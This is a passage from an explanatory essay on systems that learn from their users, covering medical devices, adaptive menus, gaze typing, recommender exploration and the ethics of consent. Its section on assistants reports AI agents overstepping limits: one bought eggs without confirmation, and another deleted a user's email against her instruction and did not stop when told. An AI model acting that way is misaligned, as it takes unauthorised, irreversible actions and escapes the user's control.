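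If the system wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse a ventilator, they may die when they wanted to live, and if it wrongly predicts that they would accept, they may spend their last weeks in a way they dreaded. Suppose the first mistake is five times as bad as the second. By the same reasoning as Horvitz's thresholds, doctors should withhold the ventilator only if the probability that the patient would refuse is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. With a predicted probability of 68%, doctors would use the ventilator in the first case and withhold it in the second. But how bad each mistake is depends on the patient's values, which the system is trying to predict.

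Such a system also could not learn from its mistakes as the others in this section do, because a patient who dies or never regains the ability to communicate after a wrong inference can't correct it. The system would have to learn from what people say about imagined illnesses, and people often change their minds when they become ill. As with other defaults based on averages, people with unusual wishes would fare worst, and the data would never include their complaints.

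Opponents also object that a correlation with age or religion isn't a reason the patient would recognise as their own, even when the prediction is right. Defenders reply that relatives are guessing too, and that a prediction could inform their decision without replacing it. Informing the decision seems safer, because a relative may know something about the patient that contradicts the prediction. That knowledge helps only if relatives and doctors feel free to disagree with the prediction.

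### How far regulators let a device keep learning

Regulators treat a device that adjusts itself within fixed rules differently from one whose rules change. A clinician who raises the frequency of an approved stimulator within its permitted range isn't altering the product. Lampert and colleagues note that some stimulators already on the market, such as Medtronic's Percept, can also adjust the current in response to brain signals. A device can adapt in this way while following a fixed rule.

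In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns, this could mean a new application for every important update. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, which is the main US route for such updates as of late 2026. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again.

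Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer's plan must describe the specific changes it intends to make and assess their benefits and risks. The plan must also set out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each update, including the standard the update has to meet. The device has to keep its original intended use, and the manufacturer can't release an update under the plan if it fails its tests.

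The guidance allows for automatic software changes and for changes that differ between hospitals or patients. A stimulator that kept learning about its owner could therefore qualify in principle. But the manufacturer would have to specify in advance what the device might learn and prove that each kind of change is safe, which is hard when the algorithm is meant to discover something unexpected. Such a plan is much easier to write for a model that engineers retrain every few months and test before release.

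The rules also focus more on the safety of the updated device than on how people share the burden of producing the update. A plan has to address the risks of each change, but there is no general limit on how many uncomfortable settings one patient may try so that the next version works better for others. Trying an unapproved device or use on patients generally counts as research, which has separate rules on ethical review and consent.

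The FDA doesn't actively regulate many low-risk products that only encourage healthy habits, so a commercial app that reminded people to brush their teeth could probably experiment with its messages without such a plan.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to the US plans. A high-risk system that continues to learn after it goes on sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered. Souei and colleagues say that the act classes brain-stimulation systems as high-risk. Few researchers seem to be preparing for these requirements. Of the 239 studies in their review, 12 discussed regulation in concrete terms, and six described how anyone would monitor, retrain or update the software once patients were using it.

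## What do wrong guesses cost in adaptive interfaces and AI assistants?

Most software that adapts to its users needs no regulator's approval, because a wrong guess usually wastes only a second or two. But these delays can add up for an office worker who opens menus dozens of times a day, and someone who types with their eyes has to undo every misread word. Because each mistake is small, researchers can run experiments that would be unethical with a brain stimulator, such as making a system guess wrong half the time and measuring how much this slows people down.

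### Menus that rearrange themselves

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) had 27 students use three kinds of menu. Each menu had a separate section at the top that made four items quicker to reach. In the static menu, these items never changed. In the adaptable menu, the students chose them. In the adaptive menu, the software chose two frequently used items and two recently used ones, and it could swap an item after every selection.

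The researchers based the task on 20 weeks of an administrative assistant's work in Microsoft Word. They relabelled the commands so that no student could rely on knowing Word. An item in the File menu, for example, might become "Paris" in a menu of cities. Each student made the same 200 selections twice with each kind of menu, and the table shows the second run.

| Menu | Time for 200 selections | Errors | Students who liked it best | Students who found it most frustrating |
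| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 306.5 s | 6.8 | 4 | 10 |
| Adaptable | 318.8 s | 6.6 | 15 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 331.6 s | 6.9 | 8 | 15 |

Selections took 8% longer with the adaptive menu than with the static one, a difference of about an eighth of a second each. The number of errors was nearly the same, so people lost the time to searching and hesitating rather than to wrong clicks.

The static menu was unrealistically good, though, because the researchers knew which items the task would use most and put those at the top. The adaptive menu started with the same four items, so its first change could only move it away from the best fixed arrangement. An ordinary menu is a fairer comparison. In the first run, before the students had customised anything, the top section of the adaptable menu was empty, so it worked like the normal menus in Word. That run took 410.7 seconds, compared with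 354.2 for the adaptive menu. The adaptive menu, helped by starting with the four best items, therefore took 14% less time than the ordinary menu most people would otherwise have had.

The 22 students who customised their menus properly were as fast with them as with the ideal ones. But the students spent an average of 142 seconds customising, which isn't included in the table. Those 22 saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need nearly 1,100 selections to make up that time, or roughly half a year at the administrative assistant's pace. Of the five students who didn't customise properly, four had used the adaptable menu first, before seeing how much a well-arranged menu helps.

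### Why a usually correct guess can slow people down

Experienced users remember where menu items are and start reaching for them before reading the menu. If an item has moved, they have to notice and search for it. Adding a shortcut can slow people down even if everything else stays in place, because they have to check whether it helps.

If looking at a shortcut takes 0.5 seconds, and finding the right item there saves 0.8 seconds compared with the usual route, then a shortcut that is right with probability p saves an average of 0.8p − 0.5 seconds. It saves time only when p is above 62.5%, so a shortcut that is right 60% of the time makes people slightly slower. Horvitz's threshold for acting gives the same 62.5%, with a benefit of 0.3 seconds for a correct guess and a harm of 0.5 seconds for a wrong one. If the software also moves familiar items around, and this adds 0.2 seconds to every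 selection, it has to be right more than 87.5% of the time to save any time.

*Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) compared three ways of adapting the toolbars in Word. One design copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. Another moved buttons out of pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, which pushed other buttons aside. The third coloured useful buttons magenta.

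Moving buttons should have saved the most clicks, because it promoted only hard-to-reach ones. But when 26 people used the designs for realistic tasks such as completing a flowchart, they preferred copying. Some complained that the moving buttons disoriented them, and that the magenta made other buttons harder to find. These tasks took too much thought for the timings to show clear differences. In a faster test, eight Microsoft researchers pressed a series of specified buttons. Copying was significantly faster than not adapting at all, while the advantage of moving could have been due to chance.

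Gajos and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies of menus disagreed. A 1994 study by Sears and Shneiderman, in which the menus changed at most once a session, found that people became faster, whereas Findlater and McGrenere's menus could change after every selection. In 1985, Greenberg and Witten had success with a menu that reorganised itself drastically, but it was a directory with over a thousand entries, too many for anyone to have learned their positions. Rearranging an interface does most harm to people who already know it well, while in recommenders newcomers often suffer most from wrong guesses.

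### Better guesses or more predictable ones

A simple rule, such as showing the last eight buttons someone used, is easy to understand but may guess badly, while a machine-learning model may guess better but seem arbitrary. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested whether predictability or accuracy matters more by giving 23 experienced computer users an extra toolbar that contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. In half the tests, the toolbar showed the most recently used buttons. In the other half, it changed at random to imitate an algorithm that nobody could understand.

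People took an average of 197 seconds to finish a set of 60 clicks with the less accurate toolbar and 177 seconds with the more accurate one. Predictability did not significantly affect speed, but it made people feel more in control.

Higher accuracy helped partly because it made people more likely to use the extra toolbar when it had the right button. They did so 86% of the time, compared with 71% at the lower accuracy. Successful use of the toolbar rose from about 35% to 60% of all clicks, although its accuracy rose by only 20 percentage points. People had learned from wrong guesses to ignore some of the right ones, so they lost time on those too.

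Eye tracking of 16 participants suggests that predictability has a smaller benefit. People looked at the toolbar without finding what they needed 41% of the time when it changed at random and 34% when it followed the simple rule. The second figure would have been 40% if they had looked every time, so they had apparently learned when not to look. The sample was small. The experiment also had no version without the extra toolbar, so it can't show whether a toolbar that is right half the time is better than none.

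Everyone in the 2008 experiment had normal vision. Findlater and McGrenere studied undergraduates, but warn that people with cognitive disabilities might find adaptive menus "entirely incomprehensible". A good shortcut saves much more time for someone who needs several seconds to move a pointer than for a student, but a button that moves at the last moment also does that person more harm.

### Typing interfaces that learn from backspaces

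*X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a typing system for people who can't use a keyboard. In the main experiment, a webcam filmed the person's eyes while they looked at one of eight words arranged in a circle, and the system guessed which word they meant. It counted the guess as wrong if they pressed backspace and as right if they went on. People have to delete wrong words anyway, so this feedback takes no extra effort.

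The system starts with an ordinary gaze tracker, which gives each word a probability. A second model, trained on the backspaces, estimates the chance that the person would keep each word. The system multiplies the two:

score of a word = (chance that the person would keep it) × (gaze tracker's probability)

Suppose the gaze tracker gives "house" a probability of 0.6 and "horse" 0.4. If earlier backspaces suggest that the person would keep "house" with probability 0.3 and "horse" with probability 0.9, multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.18 and 0.36, and the system types "horse". In the gaze experiment, the system was greedy, meaning that it always typed the word with the highest score. Users therefore had to correct its best guesses when they were wrong, but not errors from deliberately trying other words. Gao and colleagues found that choosing at random in proportion to the scores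 didn't substantially improve exploration and could make the typing worse.

Twelve people took part, with an average age of 21, and the paper doesn't mention any impairments. Each first made 250 selections with the ordinary gaze tracker, and these selections were the learning system's initial training data. This took around 17 minutes, at about four seconds per selection. If the tracker had been right 80% of the time, for example, each person would have had to correct 50 mistakes before the learning system chose its first word. Participants then made 250 selections with the learning system and another 250 with the ordinary tracker, in varying order.

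The learning system was more accurate than the ordinary tracker for 10 of the 12 users. Both started at about the same accuracy, but the ordinary tracker got worse as people shifted in their seats and the light changed, while the learning system stayed roughly as accurate as it began. So the main benefit was that users didn't have to stop and recalibrate. People for whom the ordinary tracker already worked well gained the least.

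Some of the improvement came from the users. When the researchers replayed eye images that people had produced while using the ordinary tracker, the learning system did worse than it had with images people produced while using it. People had evidently adjusted how they looked at the words to suit the system. That adjustment is useful, but users may have to learn a new one after switching to another device.

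What the system learns about one person may be useless for another. Gao and colleagues also ran their method on handwriting samples from 60 people and compared four of the people in detail. For three of them, a system trained on their own writing was at least 97% accurate, but for the fourth it was only 46% accurate. None of the four systems was more than about 6% accurate on anyone else's writing. A new user therefore can't benefit from other people's corrections, and a user with unusual writing may make many corrections and still have a poor system.

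The method also relies on people correcting mistakes consistently. The participants did so in 98.6% of selections, and when the researchers reversed some of the feedback in a simulation, the system still did better than the ordinary tracker unless the feedback was completely random. But the participants could press backspace easily. If deleting a word takes someone ten seconds, they may leave a small mistake in place, and the system will count it as a success. These omissions could be more harmful than the simulation's random errors, because people would tend to leave the same kinds of mistake each time.

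The study's participant closest to an intended user was one person with a brain implant, who chose among four buttons. The learning system was right 60.7% of the time over 300 selections, compared with an estimated 46.3% for a fixed system. The fixed system never chose the top button, while the learning system got it right 70.2% of the time when the person wanted it. The learning system still got about 118 of the 300 selections wrong. The researchers knew which button the person was supposed to choose and had mistakes backspaced automatically, so the result doesn't show how tiring it would be for the user to correct them.

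### Recommendations for people who don't know what they like

A backspace is a clear signal because the person already knows which word they want. Someone browsing videos may not know whether they would like a documentary about trains until they watch one.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who is learning their own tastes. The user keeps a range of plausible values for each type of item, and rejects a recommended item only if the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of another item's range. The recommender sees whether the user accepts, but not how much they enjoyed the item. An early acceptance may therefore mean only that the user hasn't yet learned enough to reject the item.

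A recommender that could see how much the user enjoyed each item would need a number of recommendations proportional to log(1/δ), where δ is the chance of settling on the wrong type of item. Yao and colleagues prove that if the recommender sees only acceptances and rejections, the number grows in proportion to 1/δ, for a user with a standard willingness to explore. Reducing the chance of error from 5% to 0.1% would then take about 50 times as many recommendations, instead of 2.3 times as many. A user who never says how much they liked something will therefore get more poor suggestions, although rating everything would be a burden too.

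Some researchers suggest letting users decide how much exploration they want. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender with a setting that can fill as much as two-thirds of the list with types of film the user rarely watches. Bianchi compared lists with and without exploration for 300 simulated users, each based on a real person's film ratings.

| Films in the user's history | Films in the list | Preferred no exploration | Preferred exploration |
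| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 39.2% | 60.8% |

The judge in every case was a language model, which read a list of films and chose between two sets of recommendations. It couldn't be bored by a film or pleasantly surprised by one, so its choices are weak evidence of whether people with long histories want more variety. The 51.7% is also too close to an even split to be meaningful with 300 users. People with long histories may still want more variety, since the system already knows their usual tastes and they may be tired of them.

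A bigger problem is that both lists were bad. Only 1–3% of them contained even one film that the real person later rated highly, compared with 65–80% for a standard recommender. The language model was choosing between two nearly random selections, so its preferences are weak evidence of whether people would want exploration in a service that works. The system is also meant to give users control, but no real or simulated user operated the setting.

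### What exploration costs on live platforms

Large platforms can measure these effects on real people. *Online Matching* (2023) reports a week-long YouTube test of a system that looks for good new videos. The system showed videos it was uncertain about in 1–2% of users' traffic and used the results to choose videos for everyone else.

| Share of traffic that explored | Change in satisfied engagement where it explored | Change for everyone else |
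| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.16% | +0.08% |
| 2% | −0.19% | +0.15% |

Weighted by the number of people affected, the gain was about 50 times the loss in the first case and 39 times in the second. YouTube also frequently changed which users were in the exploring group. If everyone gets an equal turn, each user bears the loss 1–2% of the time and benefits the rest of the time. Rotation is a simple way to avoid the unfairness of always exploring on the same group, but it works only because the service has many users and a bad video does little harm, so a hospital couldn't rotate patients through a dangerous dose.

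The speed of feedback matters too, because more people may see a bad video before the system uses the first viewers' reactions. The median delay between someone seeing a video and the system using their reaction was 45 minutes. When the engineers added 20 minutes to this delay, the total reward from explored videos, a mixture of satisfaction and engagement measures, fell by 12%. Adding 40 minutes lowered it by 23%.

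Some of the benefits of exploration take much longer to appear. A podcast service may want to know whether someone will still be listening to a show after 60 days, but it can't wait that long before deciding whether to recommend the show to others. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a live test in which a podcast recommender used early signs of lasting interest instead. For recently released shows, each recommendation then led to more listener activity over the following 60 days.

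In the Facebook Watch experiment described earlier, Mahajan and colleagues also found that people formed 3.5% more lasting connections with video creators when they saw exploratory videos and the recommender learned from the results. In the company's data, such connections were associated with more engagement later.

Su and colleagues tried to measure the long-term effect more directly by hiding a random part of a short-video platform's catalogue from some users for four weeks. The more videos they hid, the fewer people had a satisfying visit each day, and the gap grew over time. They conclude that exploration benefits users in the long run because it brings more videos to people's attention. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since hiding videos that people already enjoy isn't the reverse of finding new ones, and the platform predicted satisfaction with a model instead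 of asking every user.

In a separate six-week test, Su and colleagues gave a small share of users a ranking system that favoured uncertain videos. The number of people with satisfying visits rose steadily, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The people who saw the uncertain videos apparently benefited, so exploration does not always have to sacrifice some users' experience to help others.

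These are the most reliable figures on the losses caused by exploration, because they come from large numbers of real users. But they are averages of what the companies chose to measure. A loss of 0.16% could mean that everyone found their videos very slightly duller, or that a few people saw something that upset them. Companies also don't always experiment to please users. In an example from the Facebook framework that Liu and colleagues describe, an algorithm spent several days trying different settings on users to find one that would make them click 11% of the time, a target the developers had chosen.

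### Assistants that guess instead of asking

An AI agent that can edit files, send messages and spend money can do more damage with a wrong guess than a menu or a recommender. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether coding agents notice when a request is missing something. They removed important details from descriptions of real software faults and had a simulated user who could supply them if the agent asked. The agents usually went ahead without asking unless instructed to ask, and they had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones. When they did ask, they solved up to 74% more of the incomplete tasks than when they couldn't.

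*UserBench*, also from 2025, tested models on travel planning with simulated users who revealed their wishes gradually and indirectly. On average, the models' answers met all of a user's wishes only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably do better. Both studies also used language models in place of human users.

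In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post's technology columnist, wrote that he had asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Fowler wanted information, but Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and other fees, without asking him. OpenAI said that Operator should have asked for confirmation and that its safeguards had fallen short. By the reasoning behind Horvitz's thresholds, asking was clearly the better choice, because a yes-or-no question would have taken a few seconds and the unwanted purchase cost over $30.

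### Learning from edits and remembering preferences

An assistant can also learn from how people edit its work. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Ge Gao and colleagues had a language model draft summaries and emails for a simulated user, who then edited them. The system compared each draft with the edited version, wrote a short description of what the user seemed to want, and used that description for similar tasks later. The researchers measured the burden on the user by the amount of editing, which was lower than with a system that didn't learn.

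People edit text for their own reasons, just as they backspace, so giving this feedback takes no extra effort. But edits are harder to interpret than backspaces. If someone deletes a paragraph from an email to their boss, they may prefer short emails, or that paragraph may have been wrong. Someone in a hurry may also send a draft they don't much like, and the system will treat it as a success.

Once an assistant has learned a preference, it has to remember it and apply it in the right place. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested this with conversations in which a user mentioned a preference and later asked a question it affected. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time unless they got a reminder. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) used longer histories in which simulated users' preferences changed over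 time. The leading models at the time picked the reply that suited the user's current situation in only about half of cases.

Users have to repeat themselves when a model forgets their preferences, but a model that applies what it remembers too readily can spoil unrelated tasks. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to edit a photo to show his dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a Half Moon Bay sign to the background, which he hadn't asked for, because it had stored the fact that he lived there. At first he didn't know where the sign had come from.

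That mistake was harmless and easy to see. A remembered preference can do more harm when the user can't see the alternatives. For example, an assistant that remembers someone once wanted the cheapest flight may leave out more convenient flights for years without the user knowing. A remembered preference can also go out of date, as in the household-robot simulation described at the beginning.

### Approving without reading

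Many agents ask for permission before doing something risky. This protects the user only if the user reads the request, and people were clicking through such requests long before AI agents existed. In a 2012 study of Android users by Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show that users approved them without reading. Inserting some clearly harmful requests and counting how many people approved them would be a better test. But if nearly every request is fine, people have little reason to keep reading carefully, so they are likely to miss the rare one that isn't. Each unnecessary request therefore takes up the user's time and makes the next request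 a little less useful.

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In another study of Claude Code, from February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

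That can work well when the agent's mistakes are slow or reversible. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a case where they were neither. She had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest messages to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting her email. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but this had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

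Yue had stated her preference clearly, and the agent had followed it before. The weak point was that the requirement to get her approval existed only as a sentence in the agent's memory. If the email program itself had required her approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted emails on its own, even after forgetting the instruction. Such a check would follow Carey's proposal for an override that doesn't depend on the system's own calculations.

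## What would valid consent to such learning require?

Someone who lets a device learn from them agrees to actions that nobody has chosen yet, whereas someone who approves an email deletion can see which message will be deleted. Whether the person counts as a customer, a patient or a research subject partly determines what they should be told beforehand and what should happen if they change their mind.

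### Customer, patient or research subject

A customer agrees to a contract. The seller mustn't mislead them or sell them something dangerous, but usually has no duty to tell them about each experiment it runs. A clinician has to explain a treatment's risks and alternatives to a patient, accept a refusal, and choose treatments for that patient's benefit. Researchers have to tell a subject what a study is for and let them leave at any time without penalty, and a review board usually has to approve the study first.

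US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. Mollen (2025) explains in *Prototype Ethics* that these rules mostly bind institutions that take government money. People who used the toothbrushing app Oralytics in its trial were research subjects, but if a company sold the same app with the same algorithm, its users would be customers.

To judge whether a user is a research subject, we can ask whether the system would still try an action if this were the last person it would ever serve. This is a better guide than the legal label. Suppose the owner of the two-setting device will have only 20 uses left after the trials. The owner then does better with three trials of each setting than with ten. If the maker runs the longer trial anyway, to get better data for other customers, this user has 0.84 more failures for other people's benefit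 and is, to that extent, a research subject.

### Systems that run their own experiments

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) applies the principles of the Belmont Report to systems that experiment automatically. A US commission wrote that report in the 1970s, after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Bird and colleagues interpret respect for persons as protecting users' autonomy, beneficence as minimising the risk to them, and justice as distributing risk fairly.

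In an ordinary online experiment, or A/B test, an engineer picks two versions and shows each to a random group of users. A reviewer can look at both beforehand. A contextual bandit picks the actions itself and changes its choices as results come in, so there may be no fixed plan to review. Bird and colleagues warn that some common safeguards may be hard to apply to such systems, and that the systems involve services many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare.

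*Respect for Persons*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, explains that under this principle participants, not researchers, decide, even if the researcher thinks that what will happen is harmless or beneficial. An engineer who is confident that an unfamiliar gait is safe therefore still needs the wearer's agreement to try it.

Beneficence is harder to apply because an experiment can't fully serve its present participants and also produce the best evidence. *Clip-OGD* (2023) proves that no design can both give as many people as possible the better treatment and reliably measure the treatment's effect to high precision. This conflict arose in the trials of ECMO in newborns. A company that says it is "testing to improve your care" could mean either aim, and people should know which one they are agreeing to.

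Individual consent does little to make the burden of learning fair. In the warfarin simulation, for example, a patient in the most heavily burdened group might accept every dose without knowing that other patients bore almost none of the regret.

### Whether terms of service are enough

Most companies rely for consent on the terms of service that people accept when they sign up. In *Experiments and Consent*, the software developer jefftk (2019) defends experimenting without specific consent on the grounds that such consent is neither required nor customary in most fields outside academia and medicine. A shop that moves its bread to another aisle and counts the sales doesn't ask its customers first. Asking about every small change would also waste people's time, and a company that never tested anything would still make untested changes.

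*Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) reports experiments with a system that learned how to respond to suspected abuse on a social network and might sometimes act against innocent users. The researchers explained that they couldn't predict whom the system would suspect, so they would have had to ask everyone on the network for consent beforehand or interrupt each suspect at the time. They added that people who knew they were in a security study might have behaved differently, and that those who agreed might not have been typical. The reviewers concluded that the terms of service were transparent enough.

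These are good reasons to think that asking was impractical, but they don't show that anyone agreed. A better defence of the experiment is that it protected users from abuse, and asking the abusers would have undermined the experiment. The maker of an exoskeleton or a shopping agent can't use that defence, because they can easily ask the owner.

People also rarely know what the terms say. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. They reported that 98% of the students missed the clause.

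The best-known dispute is about an experiment that Facebook ran in January 2012 and published with Cornell University researchers in 2014. For a week, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread between users. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment, and users couldn't know they were in it or opt out. The average effect was tiny, but we can't tell from an average how a gloomier feed affected people who were already depressed.

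Cornell's review board decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data before Cornell's researchers became involved. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues for harmonising the rules for corporate and academic experiments, because nothing about corporate experiments justifies weaker rules. Having two sets of rules also lets researchers avoid the stricter set by leaving the experiment to a partner company.

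Harmonising them could mean basing the requirements on what an experiment might do to someone, instead of on who employs the experimenter, so that not every new button would need a review board. A general notice may be enough for a change to a button's colour, which users can at least see. Someone whose feed changes because of a new ranking algorithm may never notice, so there is a stronger case for telling them. For riskier experiments, a board of company staff and outsiders could be a workable compromise, since staff have a reason to approve their employer's projects and a wholly external board may be too slow for software tests.

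### Why people object to being tested on

Public anger about an experiment doesn't necessarily mean it treated people worse than the alternative. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on all the doctors' badges, others that the director put up posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

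The stories didn't mention consent. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers classified, 18% of people who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although the policy affected everyone without their consent.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that people may object to one of the policies rather than to the experiment. Suppose a restaurant randomly serves a dessert with either milk or peanuts. If 30% of the guests can't have milk and another 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of them, but the random choice is unacceptable to 60%. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the scenarios by estimating how people would have rated the policy they liked less. The experiments scored 3.48 on average and the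 less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared.

That reanalysis had to pair ratings from different people, so Heck, Chabris and colleagues had 1,955 people each rate both policies and the experiment in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020). In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower on average than their own less-preferred policy. About a quarter called the experiment inappropriate without calling either policy inappropriate. Although 44% ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

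Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) found the same aversion when they repeated an earlier study exactly, but they did not find it in general when they varied the scenarios. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Elbæk considers the earlier studies far too narrow to support a general claim. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the new scenarios changed several things at once and that some of the measures did show the aversion.

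Some people do object to experiments as such, but how many depends on the situation and the wording. The participants were all judging short written scenarios, and none owned a device that was learning from them. Still, the results suggest that a company may get fewer complaints if it gives everyone the same untested setting than if it openly tests which setting is better. Consent rules that covered only experiments would give companies another reason to avoid testing. Users should therefore also be told when a device is using a conservative default, since this doesn't look like an experiment.

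Rethinking Clinical Trials, a medical research site, mentions asking for consent simply, by telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and inviting them to help find out. A feeding robot could say much the same about two ways of offering a spoon.

### Agreeing to actions that nobody can list

An exoskeleton with six adjustable features and ten values for each has a million possible gaits. Its maker can't describe them all and doesn't know which ones the algorithm will try. But patients already agree to things they can't foresee in detail, for example when a doctor plans to adjust a dose over several weeks. They agree to a range of doses, a purpose and a way to stop. An exoskeleton wearer could agree to try at most 30 new gaits, with step lengths in a set range, and keep the right to end the session at any time.

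The wearer also needs to know the risk of the whole series of trials. If each new gait has a 1% chance of causing a painful stumble, the chance of at least one such stumble over 30 gaits is 26%. A consent form that gave only the 1% figure would be accurate but misleading. The form should also say whether the results will help anyone else, because a person might accept ten uncomfortable trials for their own benefit but not another ten for the manufacturer's.

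Specific limits cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. A wearer who agrees to a range of step lengths hasn't agreed to the sore hip that a particular combination of length and speed might cause. The limits therefore need to include a general one, such as stopping after any unexpected pain.

Consent to the use of data has a similar weakness. In *Taking the Person Seriously*, Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023) argue that platforms that personalise by trial and error collect and process personal data in ways that nobody can specify or predict. They argue that the EU's data protection law doesn't deal with this adequately, and they worry that such systems change people's behaviour without their consent. If a video service has spent six months shaping what someone likes to watch, their contentment with it is weaker evidence that they would have agreed to this at the start.

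### When refusing or leaving is costly

*Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (2016) applies research ethics to robots that companies sell for therapy at home. It stresses that consent must be voluntary, meaning free of coercion and unjustifiable pressure, and that vulnerable people need special consideration. Someone who can't eat without help isn't free to refuse a robot's experiments if refusing means not eating.

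Someone who refuses to let a feeding robot learn how they like to eat will unavoidably be fed less well. But if the robot could work tolerably with fixed settings, a provider that refuses to offer them is choosing to add to that loss, and is using the person's need for food to obtain their agreement. Valid consent would at least require a usable version that doesn't learn, wherever one is feasible.

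Mollen examines an extreme case of consent that is hard to withdraw: live-in laboratories, homes that researchers build to test new technology on the people who live there. Delft University of Technology, for example, has three experimental terraced houses where residents can stay for up to two years. To end the experiment, a resident has to move out, whereas someone testing a gadget in their own home can have it taken away.

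Mollen argues that this violates the right to withdraw from research without penalty. Moving is expensive (about £7,000 on average in the UK in 2020, by one estimate) and can harm mental health, and the resident may have nowhere affordable to go. Nobody intends this as a punishment, but under Mollen's definition, withdrawal penalises a participant, whatever anyone intended, if the act of withdrawing leaves them worse off than before they joined. The prospect of these losses also pressures residents to stay, so their continued participation isn't fully voluntary. Some ethicists accept limits on withdrawal from infectious disease studies, where leaving could endanger others, but Mollen sees no such danger here. Mollen proposes either cancelling out the losses from leaving or studying only people who stay briefly and have another home.

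One could object that any tenant with a temporary lease has to move eventually, and that these residents knew the terms and may have paid less than the market rent. A student who needed a room anyway may be no worse off leaving early than if they had never joined, so leaving may not be a penalty by Mollen's definition. But the argument about pressure still applies to that student, who may put up with an intrusive sensor because finding another room is too hard.

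The same reasoning applies to assistive devices. Someone who tries a feeding robot for a month and then goes back to their usual carer has lost little. But if the local authority cut the carer's hours when the robot arrived, a person who gives up the robot is left with less help than they had before the trial. The maker of the robot may have had no part in that decision, so a promise from the maker alone can't guarantee that people can stop using the robot without ending up worse off.

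People can also lose what the device has learned. In 2023, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook described a woman with epilepsy who had joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her of likely seizures. The system had learned to recognise the warning signs in her brain activity, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When the company ran out of money, she had to give up the implant, although she had tried to keep it. EU law gives people a right to take some of their personal data to another provider, but regulators read this as covering data that a person supplied or produced through their activity, not what a company inferred from it. An exoskeleton wearer could therefore leave with a record of their answers and still have to repeat the trials on a new device.

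Devices that learn have an advantage over live-in laboratories because the maker can often stop the experiment and let the user keep the device. Freezing the current settings would preserve most of what the user has gained, at least until conditions change, as they did in the gaze-typing study.

### People who never agreed

A device can affect people who have no contract with its maker and no settings to change. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. She had not agreed to take part in a test. Mollen points out that in public places researchers often can't identify their subjects, so they can't ask for consent or screen out people who need extra protection.

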